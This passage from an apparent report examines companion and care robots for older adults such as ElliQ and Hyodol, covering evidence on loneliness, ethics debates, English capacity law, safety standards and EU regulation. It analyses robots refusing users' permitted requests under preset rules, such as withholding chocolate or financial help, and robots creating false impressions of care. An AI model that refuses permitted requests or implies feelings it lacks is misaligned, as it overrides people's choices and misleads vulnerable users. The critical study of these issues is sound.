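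Starting a conversation takes more judgement than answering a request. Broadbent and colleagues acknowledge that ElliQ's prompts, which come several times a day, surprised or annoyed some users. *Recommendations for designing conversational companion robots with older adults through foundation models* cites other studies in which people found it intrusive, rude or patronising when a robot spoke first. According to Bioethics Today, older adults and family carers who tried a talking Pepper robot also worried about patronising language. Language models have not solved the practical problems. *A scoping review of generative AI and digital twins in tackling loneliness* describes a study in London and Osaka in which people complained about slow replies, awkward turn-taking and shallow conversation.

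Competent conversation also requires discretion. ElliQ is not supposed to mention medicines while a guest is in the room, and older people in Bedaf, Marti and de Witte's study wanted this kind of discretion. But the robot must detect the guest to be discreet, and the guest may not know that it is listening.

### Public programmes pay for it

New York's Office for the Aging began a pilot of ElliQ in 2022, and by September 2023 more than 300 of a planned 834 residents had one. In Washington State, a regional agency lent the robot to 20 older people in rural areas along the Pacific coast. The state then made it available in 2026 through Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people on low incomes. Fierce Healthcare's *Intuition Robotics secures Medicaid coverage for social AI robot ElliQ in Washington* reports that eligible people in two long-term care programmes can get one, with no cap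 on numbers. Skuler, Intuition Robotics' chief executive, said this was the first time Medicaid had fully paid for a social AI robot.

ElliQ costs $60 a month plus a $250 enrolment fee for people who pay for it themselves, according to AARP's *How Older Adults Are Using Robots to Reduce Isolation, Bolster Health*. Most of the older people in the studies below paid nothing. That makes the robot easier to try, but it also means the company's customer is often an agency or insurer with its own reasons for wanting people to change their habits.

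### What the code of ethics promises

*Building a companion* (Berlinger, Ackerman and colleagues, 2026) reproduces and analyses Intuition Robotics' published code of ethics. The company's founder drafted the first principles in 2016, before ElliQ existed. Under the current version, ElliQ must be honest about being a machine, act in the user's interest, never use the relationship to sell extra products, support human relationships, leave users in control of their data, and behave tactfully.

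Two of the paper's seven authors, Skuler and the product lead Gili Ilan, work for the company and contributed to the documents that the paper examines. The paper is therefore a good source on what the company intends, but it is not evidence that ElliQ behaves accordingly, because the researchers analysed documents and did not observe the robot.

ElliQ and the user negotiate wellness goals. A family carer can suggest a goal, but ElliQ must present it to the user and may promote it only if the user agrees. If a daughter suggests that her mother walk every day after lunch, ElliQ asks the mother, and it should not start reminding her about walks if she says no. By contrast, in the dementia-care software that Gu, Begum and colleagues tested, carers rewrote the plan without involving the people they looked after.

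The company's marketing is less clear about this. When Intuition Robotics announced the Medicaid coverage, it said carers could "set personalized care goals" in an app. This fits the rule if the goal remains a suggestion until the user accepts it. But a daughter who read only the announcement might expect ElliQ to start promoting the goal to her mother at once. The mother should also learn whose idea the walk was, since she may respond differently to a suggestion from her daughter than to one from a robot.

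Health professionals have more power. If the user connects ElliQ to them, they set some goals directly, such as medication instructions and appointment reminders. The user agrees once, to the connection, rather than to each goal. This is sensible for the dose, which ElliQ shouldn't negotiate. It is harder to justify continuing the reminders after the user has decided to stop taking the tablets. It would be better if the doctor controlled what ElliQ says about the dose and the user controlled whether it reminds her.

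### Do the user's wishes guide everything?

The company promises in the code that "the wishes of the user guide all interactions and decision making". It also describes ElliQ's power to "promote and drive human behavior change" and says the user's wishes should govern unprompted recommendations "when possible".

These statements can be compatible if the user wants to change. A woman may want stronger legs and still never feel like exercising. If she agrees to a goal of exercising ten minutes a day, the goal remains hers as long as she can drop it. A prompt when she feels lazy then supports one of her wishes against another, as Emma's drinking limit would for Emma.

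Her agreement is weaker evidence of what she wants if she gives it to please the robot. The company acknowledges that users often trust and follow ElliQ's recommendations, and someone with few other people to talk to may be reluctant to disappoint it. One of the Swiss nursing home residents didn't want to burden a robot. ElliQ could reduce this problem by asking every few weeks whether she still wants the goal, and by making "no" as easy to say as "yes".

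The promise fails more clearly where the company has decided something in advance. ElliQ can't access or manage financial data, even if the user asks it to. This protects people from fraud and from a relative or stranger who might use the robot to reach their money, but it also means the robot can't help a user with poor eyesight check a bank statement. This refusal is still better than withholding Marie's water, because the company can explain the limit before the user accepts the robot, and the user can get help elsewhere.

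ElliQ also limits how often it approaches the user each day, to avoid making them over-reliant, but it doesn't limit how often the user can approach it. Participants in the Washington pilot interacted with ElliQ an average of 60 times a day, so a person could still spend much of the day talking to it. Leaving users unrestricted may be right, since it would be cruel for the robot to stop answering a lonely person. But the limit mainly protects people from pestering and does little to prevent dependence.

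Broadbent and colleagues describe another reason for caution. The company gauges a user's trust in ElliQ by how often and how consistently they talk to it, and by how varied and deep the conversations are, but a dependent user would also score highly on all of these.

ElliQ may also serve the interests of whoever pays for it. Its newer functions estimate fall risk, screen for depression and anxiety, and alert clinicians when a user's condition seems to change. Skuler told Fierce Healthcare that the company had to show health plans a return on investment, as well as benefits to older people. Yet in the code, the company promises companionship "free from commercial interests or ulterior motives". When ElliQ asks a man whether he has been feeling down, the question may be part of a screening test that also helps his insurer meet a quality target. He should know that he is taking the test, even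 though it could find an illness he has hidden from everyone.

He should also know who will see the answer. The company says it shares data only with explicit and specific permission from users who truly understand what they are agreeing to. In the programmes that Broadbent and colleagues studied, users consented to sharing data with partners through the privacy policy and terms of service, which is a much lower standard.

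So the user's wishes decide which personal goals ElliQ promotes, but "all interactions" is an overstatement, because the company, clinicians and payers shape much of the rest. Many people would accept that arrangement if someone explained it to them.

### What the surveys and trials found

Most of the figures on ElliQ and loneliness come from surveys without a comparison group. In the main one, 173 of 278 users answered questions after at least 30 days with the robot. Of these, 80 percent agreed that they felt less lonely with it, 74 percent said their quality of life was better or very much better, and 56 percent agreed that it helped them connect with other people. Skuler and Ilan helped write the paper that reports these results.

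The people who didn't answer had used ElliQ on fewer days. If none of them felt less lonely, the share who did would be

0.80 × 173 / 278 ≈ 0.50

That is a pessimistic assumption, but it shows how much depends on the missing answers. ElliQ also asked the questions itself, and a person who sees it as a friend may not want to say it hasn't helped.

On its blog, Intuition Robotics gave a higher figure for what appears to be the same survey, with 95.9 percent of respondents less lonely, possibly because it counted people who agreed only slightly. New York's agency and the company also announced that ElliQ had reduced loneliness by 95 percent, Robotics 24/7 reported. Elsewhere, the company describes that figure, which came from 107 users, as the share of participants who reported feeling less lonely. It doesn't measure how much their loneliness fell, since someone who felt slightly better would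 count as much as someone who was no longer lonely.

The Washington pilot also reported less loneliness in 95 percent of participants. They averaged 145 health activities and 130 wellness activities a year, or less than one a day in total. With 60 interactions a day, people seem to have used ElliQ far more for company and entertainment than for the habits it promotes, although one activity may include many interactions.

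A randomised trial could have given a much better answer. Baycrest's *Effects of a Proactive Social Robot for Older Adults in Reducing Loneliness* describes one in which people aged 70 or over living alone either got ElliQ for eight weeks or waited eight weeks for it. The researchers aimed for 100 participants and enrolled 54. Baycrest gives July 2020 as the end date, and the trial's registry entry has no results. Baycrest's *ElliQ Study Protocol* (2019) names Intuition Robotics as the sponsor.

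In October 2026 the University of Texas Medical Branch was recruiting people aged 65 and over to live with ElliQ for about eight weeks. The study's leader, Melissa Morrow, points out in the Sealy Center on Aging's *The Future of Aging at Home Starts Here* (2026) that people may not want a device even if it does everything its makers intended. Her team will treat not wanting the device as a finding, one that the satisfaction surveys could easily miss.

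The strongest trial of a talking robot in private homes tested a small robot called BOCCO emo, not ElliQ. In *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Digital Social Robots in Reducing Loneliness*, Murayama and Takase (2025) recruited lonely people who lived alone in and around Tokyo, and randomly gave half of them the robot for four weeks. On a loneliness scale from 20 to 80, scores fell by 3.7 points among the 34 people with the robot and by 0.6 among the 34 without it. The difference of 3.1 points was statistically significant (95 percent confidence interval 0.4 to 5.9).

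The researchers had planned the trial around a difference of 7 points, which they considered meaningful, and even the top of the interval is below that. More importantly, trained human operators wrote the robot's replies. They answered participants' messages sympathetically at any hour of the day, and the robot read their answers aloud. The trial is therefore good evidence that people benefit when a human answers them through a robot, but much weaker evidence that they benefit from software like ElliQ's.

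Other controlled studies have been short. *A scoping review of generative AI and digital twins in tackling loneliness* includes a two-month study of 60 older people in which those with an AI care robot improved more on loneliness and depression than a control group. The eight studies in *Effectiveness of AI-based conversational and socially assistive agents in older adults* lasted two to 12 weeks, whereas people who get ElliQ through Medicaid may keep it for years.

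### Hyodol, the robot grandchild

South Korea's Hyodol, by contrast, is a soft doll about 50 cm tall that plays the part of a grandchild. It reminds people about meals and medicine and, according to *Investigating Older Adults' Use of a Socially Assistive Robot*, asks them to hold its hand after they have taken their tablets. Some owners knit clothes for it or tuck it in at night.

Jung, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Socially Assistive Robot Hyodol for Depressive Symptoms of Community-Dwelling Older Adults*, followed 278 people in areas with few doctors for about six months. Most were widowed, and 93 percent lived alone. The researchers separately analysed 14 people whom clinicians had diagnosed with significant depressive symptoms:

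| Measure | All 278 participants | The 14 with a diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Depression, older people's scale (0 to 15) | 6.69 → 5.05 | 9.32 → 8.14 |
| Depression, general scale (0 to 27) | 4.87 → 3.77 | 5.12 → 6.86 |
| Loneliness (20 to 80) | 44.0 → 41.3 | 49.1 → 48.4 |
| Taking medicine as prescribed (0 to 20, higher is better) | 11.2 → 12.2 | 11.1 → 12.2 |

All the changes in the first column were statistically significant, and none in the second were. The second column covers only 14 people, too few to show that Hyodol fails to help those who are clinically depressed. Their medicine scores rose about as much as everyone else's, but one of their two depression scores got worse.

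The main weakness is that every participant had a robot, so there was no control group. The first survey took place in winter and the second between July and November, and participants also had home care visits and video interviews about their mood. Any of these could have helped. The loneliness score fell by 2.7 points, less than in the Tokyo robot group, and we can't tell how much of that fall was due to the robot.

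Hyodol also shares its monitoring data with the user's guardian and local welfare centre. This could bring help quickly to a remote village, but it fits poorly with the robot's role as a grandchild, because a man who tells a grandchild that he has stopped eating properly may not expect the welfare centre to find out.

Lee, Baek and Park (2026) looked more closely at dependence in *Mysterious cohabitation with socially assistive robots among three underserved groups*. They gave Hyodol a ChatGPT model and analysed eight months of conversation with 12 frequent users. Four were older adults, four were middle-aged men and four had disabilities. Users gave the robot orders at first, but gradually began to ask how it was feeling. One older user told it, "I feel lonely without you." Some of the older adults became a little less lonely, but several of the middle-aged men, who talked to it most, stayed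 as lonely as before or became lonelier.

Jung and colleagues had found the reverse: depression fell most among people who chatted most. Neither study can show what effect chatting had, because people may talk more when their mood is improving or when their lives are getting worse. Both results still count against measuring success by the number of conversations. Participants in the later study wanted to control how often the robot spoke and how emotional it sounded, which would let users set their own limits on closeness.

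### Can a machine care about anyone?

ElliQ must never present itself as human, and it reminds users who seem confused that it is a robot. Its lamp-like shape also makes it harder to mistake for a person. But a robot can disclose that it is a robot and still give the impression that it cares. Robert and Linda Sparrow's *In the Hands of Machines?* (2006) raised the classic objection to giving that impression.

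The Sparrows argue that older people need attention from someone who understands what they are going through. A robot has no feelings and no experience of bereavement or mortality, so it can only act as if it cared. Anyone who takes comfort from this has either mistaken the act for real concern or chosen to ignore the difference. The Sparrows think such comfort is worth little, because people want others to love them, not just to feel loved. A person could therefore prefer a robot's company and still be worse off. They conclude that substituting robots for real social contact is unethical, and predict that cost pressures would lead care providers to do so.

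A widow might look forward to her son's weekly phone calls, then find out that he has been paying an actor to make them. The calls cheered her up, but she would rightly feel a loss, even though her son had never been the one calling. ElliQ's user knows she is talking to a robot, so her comfort may depend only on the kind of illusion that makes a reader cry over a novel.

Sharkey and Sharkey doubt that knowing a companion is a robot is always enough. In *Granny and the Robots*, they warned that robot companions could deceive and infantilise older people, though they thought carefully introduced robots could also create opportunities for social contact. In *We Need to Talk About Deception in Social Robotics!* (2021), they argue that a robot can deceive someone even if nobody intends it to, and that what matters is whether its appearance and behaviour create harmful false beliefs. On this view,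 ElliQ's reminders that it is a robot are not a complete defence. If a woman stops telling her friends about her chest pains because she feels that ElliQ is looking after her, she is harmed even if the company never meant to deceive her.

Shannon Vallor argues in *Carebots and Caregivers* (2011) that looking after someone develops the carer's empathy and teaches them to give and accept help, so a society that handed this work to machines could lose those virtues. A son who leaves the daily chat to ElliQ, for example, might become worse at talking to his mother. Vallor also recognises that an exhausted carer may be unable to care well, and that a robot could help by doing some of the work.

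Mark Coeckelbergh replied that the critics compare robots with an ideal. In *Health Care, Capabilities, and AI Assistive Technologies* (2010), he distinguishes routine, shallow care from deep care, which involves feeling. Human carers often provide only shallow care, so it seems unfair to reject robots for failing to provide deep care. In *Care Robots and the Future of ICT-Mediated Elderly Care* (2016), he denies that deception in care is always wrong or that robots necessarily confine people to a false world. He adds that future older people will know digital technology well and may want different things from it.

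His first reply weakens the claim that shallow care has no value, but poor human care is also a reason to improve human care. A rushed carer who feels nothing one day may still be moved by a resident's distress the next, while a robot never will be if the Sparrows are right about machines.

In *Robot Caregivers: Harbingers of Expanded Freedom for All?* (2010), Jason Borenstein and Yvette Pearson defended robots on the grounds that they could give people more freedom. They use the capabilities approach, which judges how well a person's life is going by what they are actually able to do and be. A robot that provides some help and company could make an older woman less dependent on her relatives, who could then visit because they want to. Borenstein and Pearson want robots to complement human carers, not replace them.

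Borenstein and Pearson's hope and the Sparrows' fear both depend partly on how robots affect human contact. Murayama and Takase found no significant change in how often people met or spoke to friends and relatives, but their study lasted four weeks, which is too short for a family to drift away. Most surveyed ElliQ users said it helped them connect with others, which mildly supports Borenstein and Pearson.

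The Sparrows' argument is strongest against using a robot to replace people. Nothing in the evidence suggests that ElliQ can meet the need to matter to somebody. The argument is much weaker when a widow is awake at three in the morning, knows she is talking to a machine and would otherwise have nobody to talk to. Her imaginary trip to Venice deceives no one. But the robot would be deceiving her if it said it had missed her, so a stricter code would forbid it to claim feelings as well as to claim to be human.

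The company can write that rule, but it can't control how care agencies use the robot. Washington offers ElliQ alongside existing home care, and Skuler argues that keeping people independent for longer will save the state money. If officials later decided that a woman with ElliQ needed fewer visits from her carer, she would lose human company because she had accepted a robot meant to supplement it.

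## What law and technical standards require

Intuition Robotics can change its code of ethics at any time, but it has to obey the law. Capacity law limits who may overrule an older person, but it is written with human carers in mind. Product law sets the conditions for selling a robot and deals mainly with injury. Neither fully covers what happens when a robot refuses a request.

### Who may overrule someone in England

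The *Mental Capacity Act 2005*, which covers England and Wales, starts with principles for anyone who decides or acts on another person's behalf. A carer must assume that a person has capacity unless somebody establishes otherwise. She must take "all practicable steps" to help him decide before she treats him as unable to. Examples in the Act's official notes include finding a place where he feels comfortable and bringing in an expert to help him express his views. She also can't treat him as unable to decide "merely because he makes an unwise decision". If he does lack capacity, she must act in his best interests and consider whether something less restrictive would work as well.

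Derby City Council's guide *Mental Capacity Act 2005* explains that an assessment of mental capacity concerns a specific decision at a particular time. The person must be able to understand the relevant information, remember it long enough to decide, weigh it and communicate a choice. Under the Act, someone who can't do all of this lacks capacity only if the cause is an impairment or disturbance of the mind or brain, rather than stubbornness, for example.

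Best interests include more than health. The decision-maker must consider the person's past and present wishes, feelings, beliefs and values, and consult carers and others close to the person where practicable. The Act therefore includes both the earlier values Dworkin emphasised and the present feelings Dresser emphasised, without ranking them. In *Aintree v James* (2013), the UK Supreme Court held that decision-makers should look at the matter from the patient's point of view.

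### Article 12 and supported decisions

Article 12 of the UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities (2006) gives disabled people legal capacity on an equal basis with others. It requires states to provide the support people need to exercise it, with safeguards that respect their "rights, will and preferences".

The UN committee that monitors the convention interpreted the article in its *General Comment No. 1* (2014). The committee wants states to replace systems in which one person decides for another with systems that support people in making their own decisions. If serious efforts fail to establish what a person wants, supporters should act on the best interpretation of the person's will and preferences, not on their own view of the person's best interests.

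The committee's interpretation is influential but not binding. Australia and Canada, for example, formally declared that they understand the convention to allow substitute decisions in some circumstances. The UK ratified the convention in 2009, but Parliament has not made it part of domestic law, so an English court would apply the 2005 Act.

### A robot refuses to fetch chocolate

Suppose a woman with diabetes and moderate dementia lives in an English care home. She asks a robot for the chocolate in her drawer, which she can't reach. Her care plan limits sugar to mealtimes, so the robot refuses.

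Under the Act, someone has to consider whether the woman can make this decision now. A nurse might check that the woman's hearing aid is on, then explain that chocolate will raise her blood sugar and that high blood sugar can damage her eyes and feet over time. If the woman understands this and says that at 88 she would rather have the chocolate, she probably has capacity. The nurse can advise against it, but the Act gives the nurse no authority to prevent it.

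The Act doesn't oblige anyone to fetch the chocolate either. English law protects the right to refuse care more strongly than any right to demand a service, so having a robot lift someone against her will is much harder to defend legally than having it refuse to go to a drawer. But this woman depends on the robot to reach her own belongings, so its refusal has the same effect as taking the chocolate away, which the home would have to justify.

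If the woman can't understand or weigh the risk of eating chocolate, the nurse must consider her blood sugar, how much she enjoys it, and how a refusal would affect her. Giving her one square and testing her blood sugar would be less restrictive than refusing outright.

On the committee's reading of Article 12, the woman's right to choose would not depend on a test of her mental abilities. The nurse would give her whatever help she needed to decide, then respect her choice. If her wishes were unclear, evidence from her past could matter, for example if she had spent years asking her daughter to keep sweets out of the house.

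The Act and the committee's reading will often lead to the same outcome, with the woman getting one square of chocolate. They are more likely to differ if she wants the whole box when her blood sugar is already dangerously high and her dementia has made her forget that she has diabetes. The Act would allow the nurse to refuse. Refusal is harder to justify under the committee's reading, because the woman has expressed a clear preference. A supporter of that reading could argue that her will, taken as a whole, includes staying well, but this comes close to a judgement about her best interests.

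### Why a fixed setting fits poorly

Both approaches require someone to pay attention to the woman when she asks for sweets. A setting that blocks sweets applies an earlier decision to every request until somebody changes it. It also reverses the presumption of capacity, because the robot treats her as unable to decide until she persuades the staff that she can.

Section 5 of the *Mental Capacity Act 2005* protects people from some kinds of liability when they care for someone who can't consent. The protection applies only if they have taken reasonable steps to check the person's capacity, and reasonably believe that the person lacks it and that the care is in the person's best interests. A robot can't rely on this protection because it isn't a legal person. The manager who chose the setting is a person, but she wasn't in the room and may have no belief about this request.

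A carer who restrains someone must also reasonably believe that the restraint is necessary to prevent harm to that person, and the restraint must be proportionate to the likelihood and seriousness of the harm. In simulation, AIREC learned to hold people more tightly when something pushed them. If a robot did this to a man who was struggling to get free, nobody would have judged whether the restraint was justified.

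Human carers also follow plans made in advance. For most everyday decisions, such as whether to give a resident a biscuit, they need only a reasonable belief about the resident's capacity, not a formal assessment. But a carer can notice that the resident is thinking clearly that day and depart from the plan. A robot would fit the law better if it were set to fetch a carer instead of refusing a request.

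An adult with capacity can make an advance decision to refuse a particular medical treatment. A valid decision binds doctors if she later loses capacity, and she can withdraw it at any time before then. A limit on sweets that she chose herself would not have this legal force, but it would be good evidence of her wishes. A limit her son set in an app would carry much less weight. Even if he held a power of attorney for her welfare, he could use it only for decisions she was unable to make.

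### ISO 13482: safety

ISO 13482 is the main international safety standard for personal care robots. The 2014 edition covers robots that do household tasks, physically assist movement or carry people (ISO, 2014). Its replacement, *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots*, had reached the final draft stage by mid-2026. ISO (2026) did not list it among the standards published in July, so the 2014 edition was still current at the start of August.

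Manufacturers begin with a risk assessment. The draft that ISO (2024) circulated for comment covers hazards such as batteries, falls, collisions and wrong decisions by the robot. For most hazards, the manufacturer first tries to remove the danger through design, then adds safeguards, warns users about the remaining risks and checks that the measures work. A safety function must be more reliable when the possible harm is more severe, more likely or harder for the person to avoid. The last factor matters for a frail person who can't step out of the robot's way.

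According to BSI's *Robotics. Application of ISO 13482. Safety-related test methods*, the manufacturer also chooses which tests to run, based on its own risk assessment. A manufacturer that doesn't consider lifting someone who has said no to be a hazard may never test for it.

BSI's *Personal care robots*, a consumer brochure, states that the 2014 standard does not cover ethical issues. The 2024 draft has clauses on mental stress, autonomous decisions and data privacy, but no clause heading mentions consent or refusal. The draft defines "allowed contact" as contact that the manufacturer permits, and the definition does not require permission from the person being touched.

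The requirements for stopping a robot come closest to protecting a person's refusal. They matter a great deal when a robot is lifting someone, but a robot that stops reliably on command could still ask that person to exercise 40 times a day.

The draft also drops the clauses on robots that carry people and sets no requirements for transporting them. As a result, the standard may not cover the most dangerous part of AIREC's job, moving a person from bed to wheelchair. It also excludes robots sold as medical devices, which have their own rules.

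Jae-Seong Lee, a technology policy researcher in South Korea, criticised the revision in IEEE Spectrum's *Home Robot Safety Is All About Relationships* (2026). He argues that a robot changes what a person does, which changes what the robot does next, so testing the robot alone can't show that the two are safe together. The revision recognises such hazards but has no binding criteria or test methods for them. Lee also objects that the groups writing the standard don't systematically include older people, and asks whose way of walking will count as normal.

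His criticism applies to refusals. A test could measure whether a robot stops prompting after a person says "no", how often it mistakes silence for agreement, and whether a user can find out who set a rule. These tests would not require engineers to decide what choices a person should make, such as how much chocolate to eat.

### IEC 63310: performance at home

IEC 63310, *Functional performance criteria for AAL robots used in connected home environment*, first published in January 2025, covers how well a robot does its job. AAL stands for active assisted living, the use of technology and social support to improve people's lives. The standard excludes safety requirements and medical robots, so a manufacturer can't use it in place of ISO 13482.

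The standard's general requirements cover power consumption, noise, usability, accessibility and reliability. Other requirements cover particular services, including monitoring, communication, and help with activities and moving around. China Daily (2025) reported that the standard classifies robots' functions and performance by how much assistance the older user needs. This helps buyers because a robot that suits someone who forgets appointments may be no help to someone who can't stand up.

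The standard groups reminders with emergency alarms under monitoring. It defines functional performance as a product's ability to achieve its intended functions. By that definition, a medicine reminder that sounds on time every day could perform very well even if the user had asked it to stop.

As in the ISO draft, no heading covers refusal or consent. The headings on usability and personalised information could cover some of a user's wishes, such as larger text or a quieter voice. But a robot that is easy to use can still follow a plan its user rejects.

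### The EU rules and when they apply

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act bans AI systems that exploit people's vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a particular social or economic situation. The ban applies only if the system's purpose or effect is to materially distort someone's behaviour in a way that causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. A company can therefore break the ban without intending to distort anyone's behaviour.

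A robot would probably break this rule if it used a lonely man's attachment to it to persuade him to hand over his savings. Nagging Marie to walk to the window would probably be allowed, because the walk is unlikely to cause her significant harm. The ban therefore protects older people from harmful manipulation much better than from unwanted pressure to do something healthy.

In 2026, an amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed several of the AI Act's dates. It appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 24 July, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), and Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* gives 27 July as the day it entered into force. *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, from Slovenia's communications regulator AKOS, notes that the delays do not cover the duty on makers of AI systems that interact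 directly with people.

| Rule | Applies from | Relevance to robot caregivers |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act: ban on exploiting age | 2 February 2025 | Prohibits harmful manipulation |
| AI Act: telling people they are dealing with AI | 2 August 2026 | Covers talking robots, unless it is obvious |
| Machinery Regulation | 20 January 2027 | Sets safety requirements for new machines |
| AI Act: listed high-risk uses | 2 December 2027 | May cover software that infers emotions from bodily signals |
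| AI Act: high-risk AI built into products | 2 August 2028 | Machinery has separate treatment |

The separate treatment matters because most robots that move around or lift people are machinery. KAN's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, from a German body that works on safety standards, says that the requirements for high-risk AI in machinery will come solely from the Machinery Regulation. The European Commission is to add the necessary health and safety rules. SCL's *Council of the EU approves AI Omnibus reforms* describes the change more broadly, as removing machinery from the AI Act's direct application. This leaves some doubt about whether the ban on exploiting vulnerabilities due to age still covers every care robot. It would be odd if the law banned a chatbot from manipulating an older person but allowed a mobile robot to do the same.

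The Machinery Regulation, which replaces a 2006 directive, covers mental as well as physical safety and requires manufacturers to reduce psychological stress from interacting with a machine. Where relevant, a machine designed to operate with some autonomy must respond to people appropriately and tell its operators what it is going to do and why.

This requirement could help someone whose robot refuses to open the curtains, because the robot would have to give a reason she could understand. But an "operator" is someone who operates, installs, maintains or moves the machine, which seems to include a person who gives the robot orders. Someone the robot lifts on a carer's instructions may be only an "exposed person", meaning someone in the danger zone, although he has the most need to know what it will do next. An explanation also doesn't entitle either of them to change the robot's decision.

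### Who is liable when harm follows

A person injured by a robot can't sue the robot and has to claim against a company or another person. In the EU, a new Product Liability Directive covers products put on the market after 9 December 2026, and it treats software as a product. The injured person must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage, but she doesn't have to prove that the manufacturer was careless. A court can presume either the defect or the causal link if she shows that it is likely and technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove.

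A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider the needs of the group the product is meant for. Suppose a robot sold for diabetes care refuses to give sugar to a woman whose blood sugar is dangerously low, and she collapses. If the manufacturer supplied the rule without an exception for this emergency, she has a strong claim against the manufacturer. If the care home added the rule, her main claim is probably against the home for negligence. A home that substantially modifies a robot outside the manufacturer's control can also be liable as a manufacturer.

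A claim for compensation is harder to win if the robot did what the person asked. Suppose Emma asks for a whisky, the robot brings it, and she falls. If she had the capacity to choose the drink, a court might find that the robot was not defective, or reduce her compensation because she was partly at fault. She would have a stronger claim if the robot mixed bleach and ammonia at her request, because people can reasonably expect a household robot not to produce toxic gas.

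In England, the Consumer Protection Act 1987 makes manufacturers liable for defective products without proof of carelessness, though it is less clear whether the Act covers software alone. Care homes can be liable for negligence, which section 5 of the Mental Capacity Act does not excuse. Touching someone without consent or another legal justification can be battery without causing injury. A care home could therefore face a claim if its robot lifts a woman after she has said no, even if she is unharmed.

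For requests like Emma's, the EU directive gives manufacturers some reason to prefer a robot that refuses. It provides compensation for death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and certain losses of property and data. Emma may have an arguable claim if she falls after drinking, but she probably has none under the directive if her robot refuses her a drink every evening for three years. If she were the customer, she could buy a different robot, but if a public agency supplied hers, she would have to persuade the agency to change the setting.
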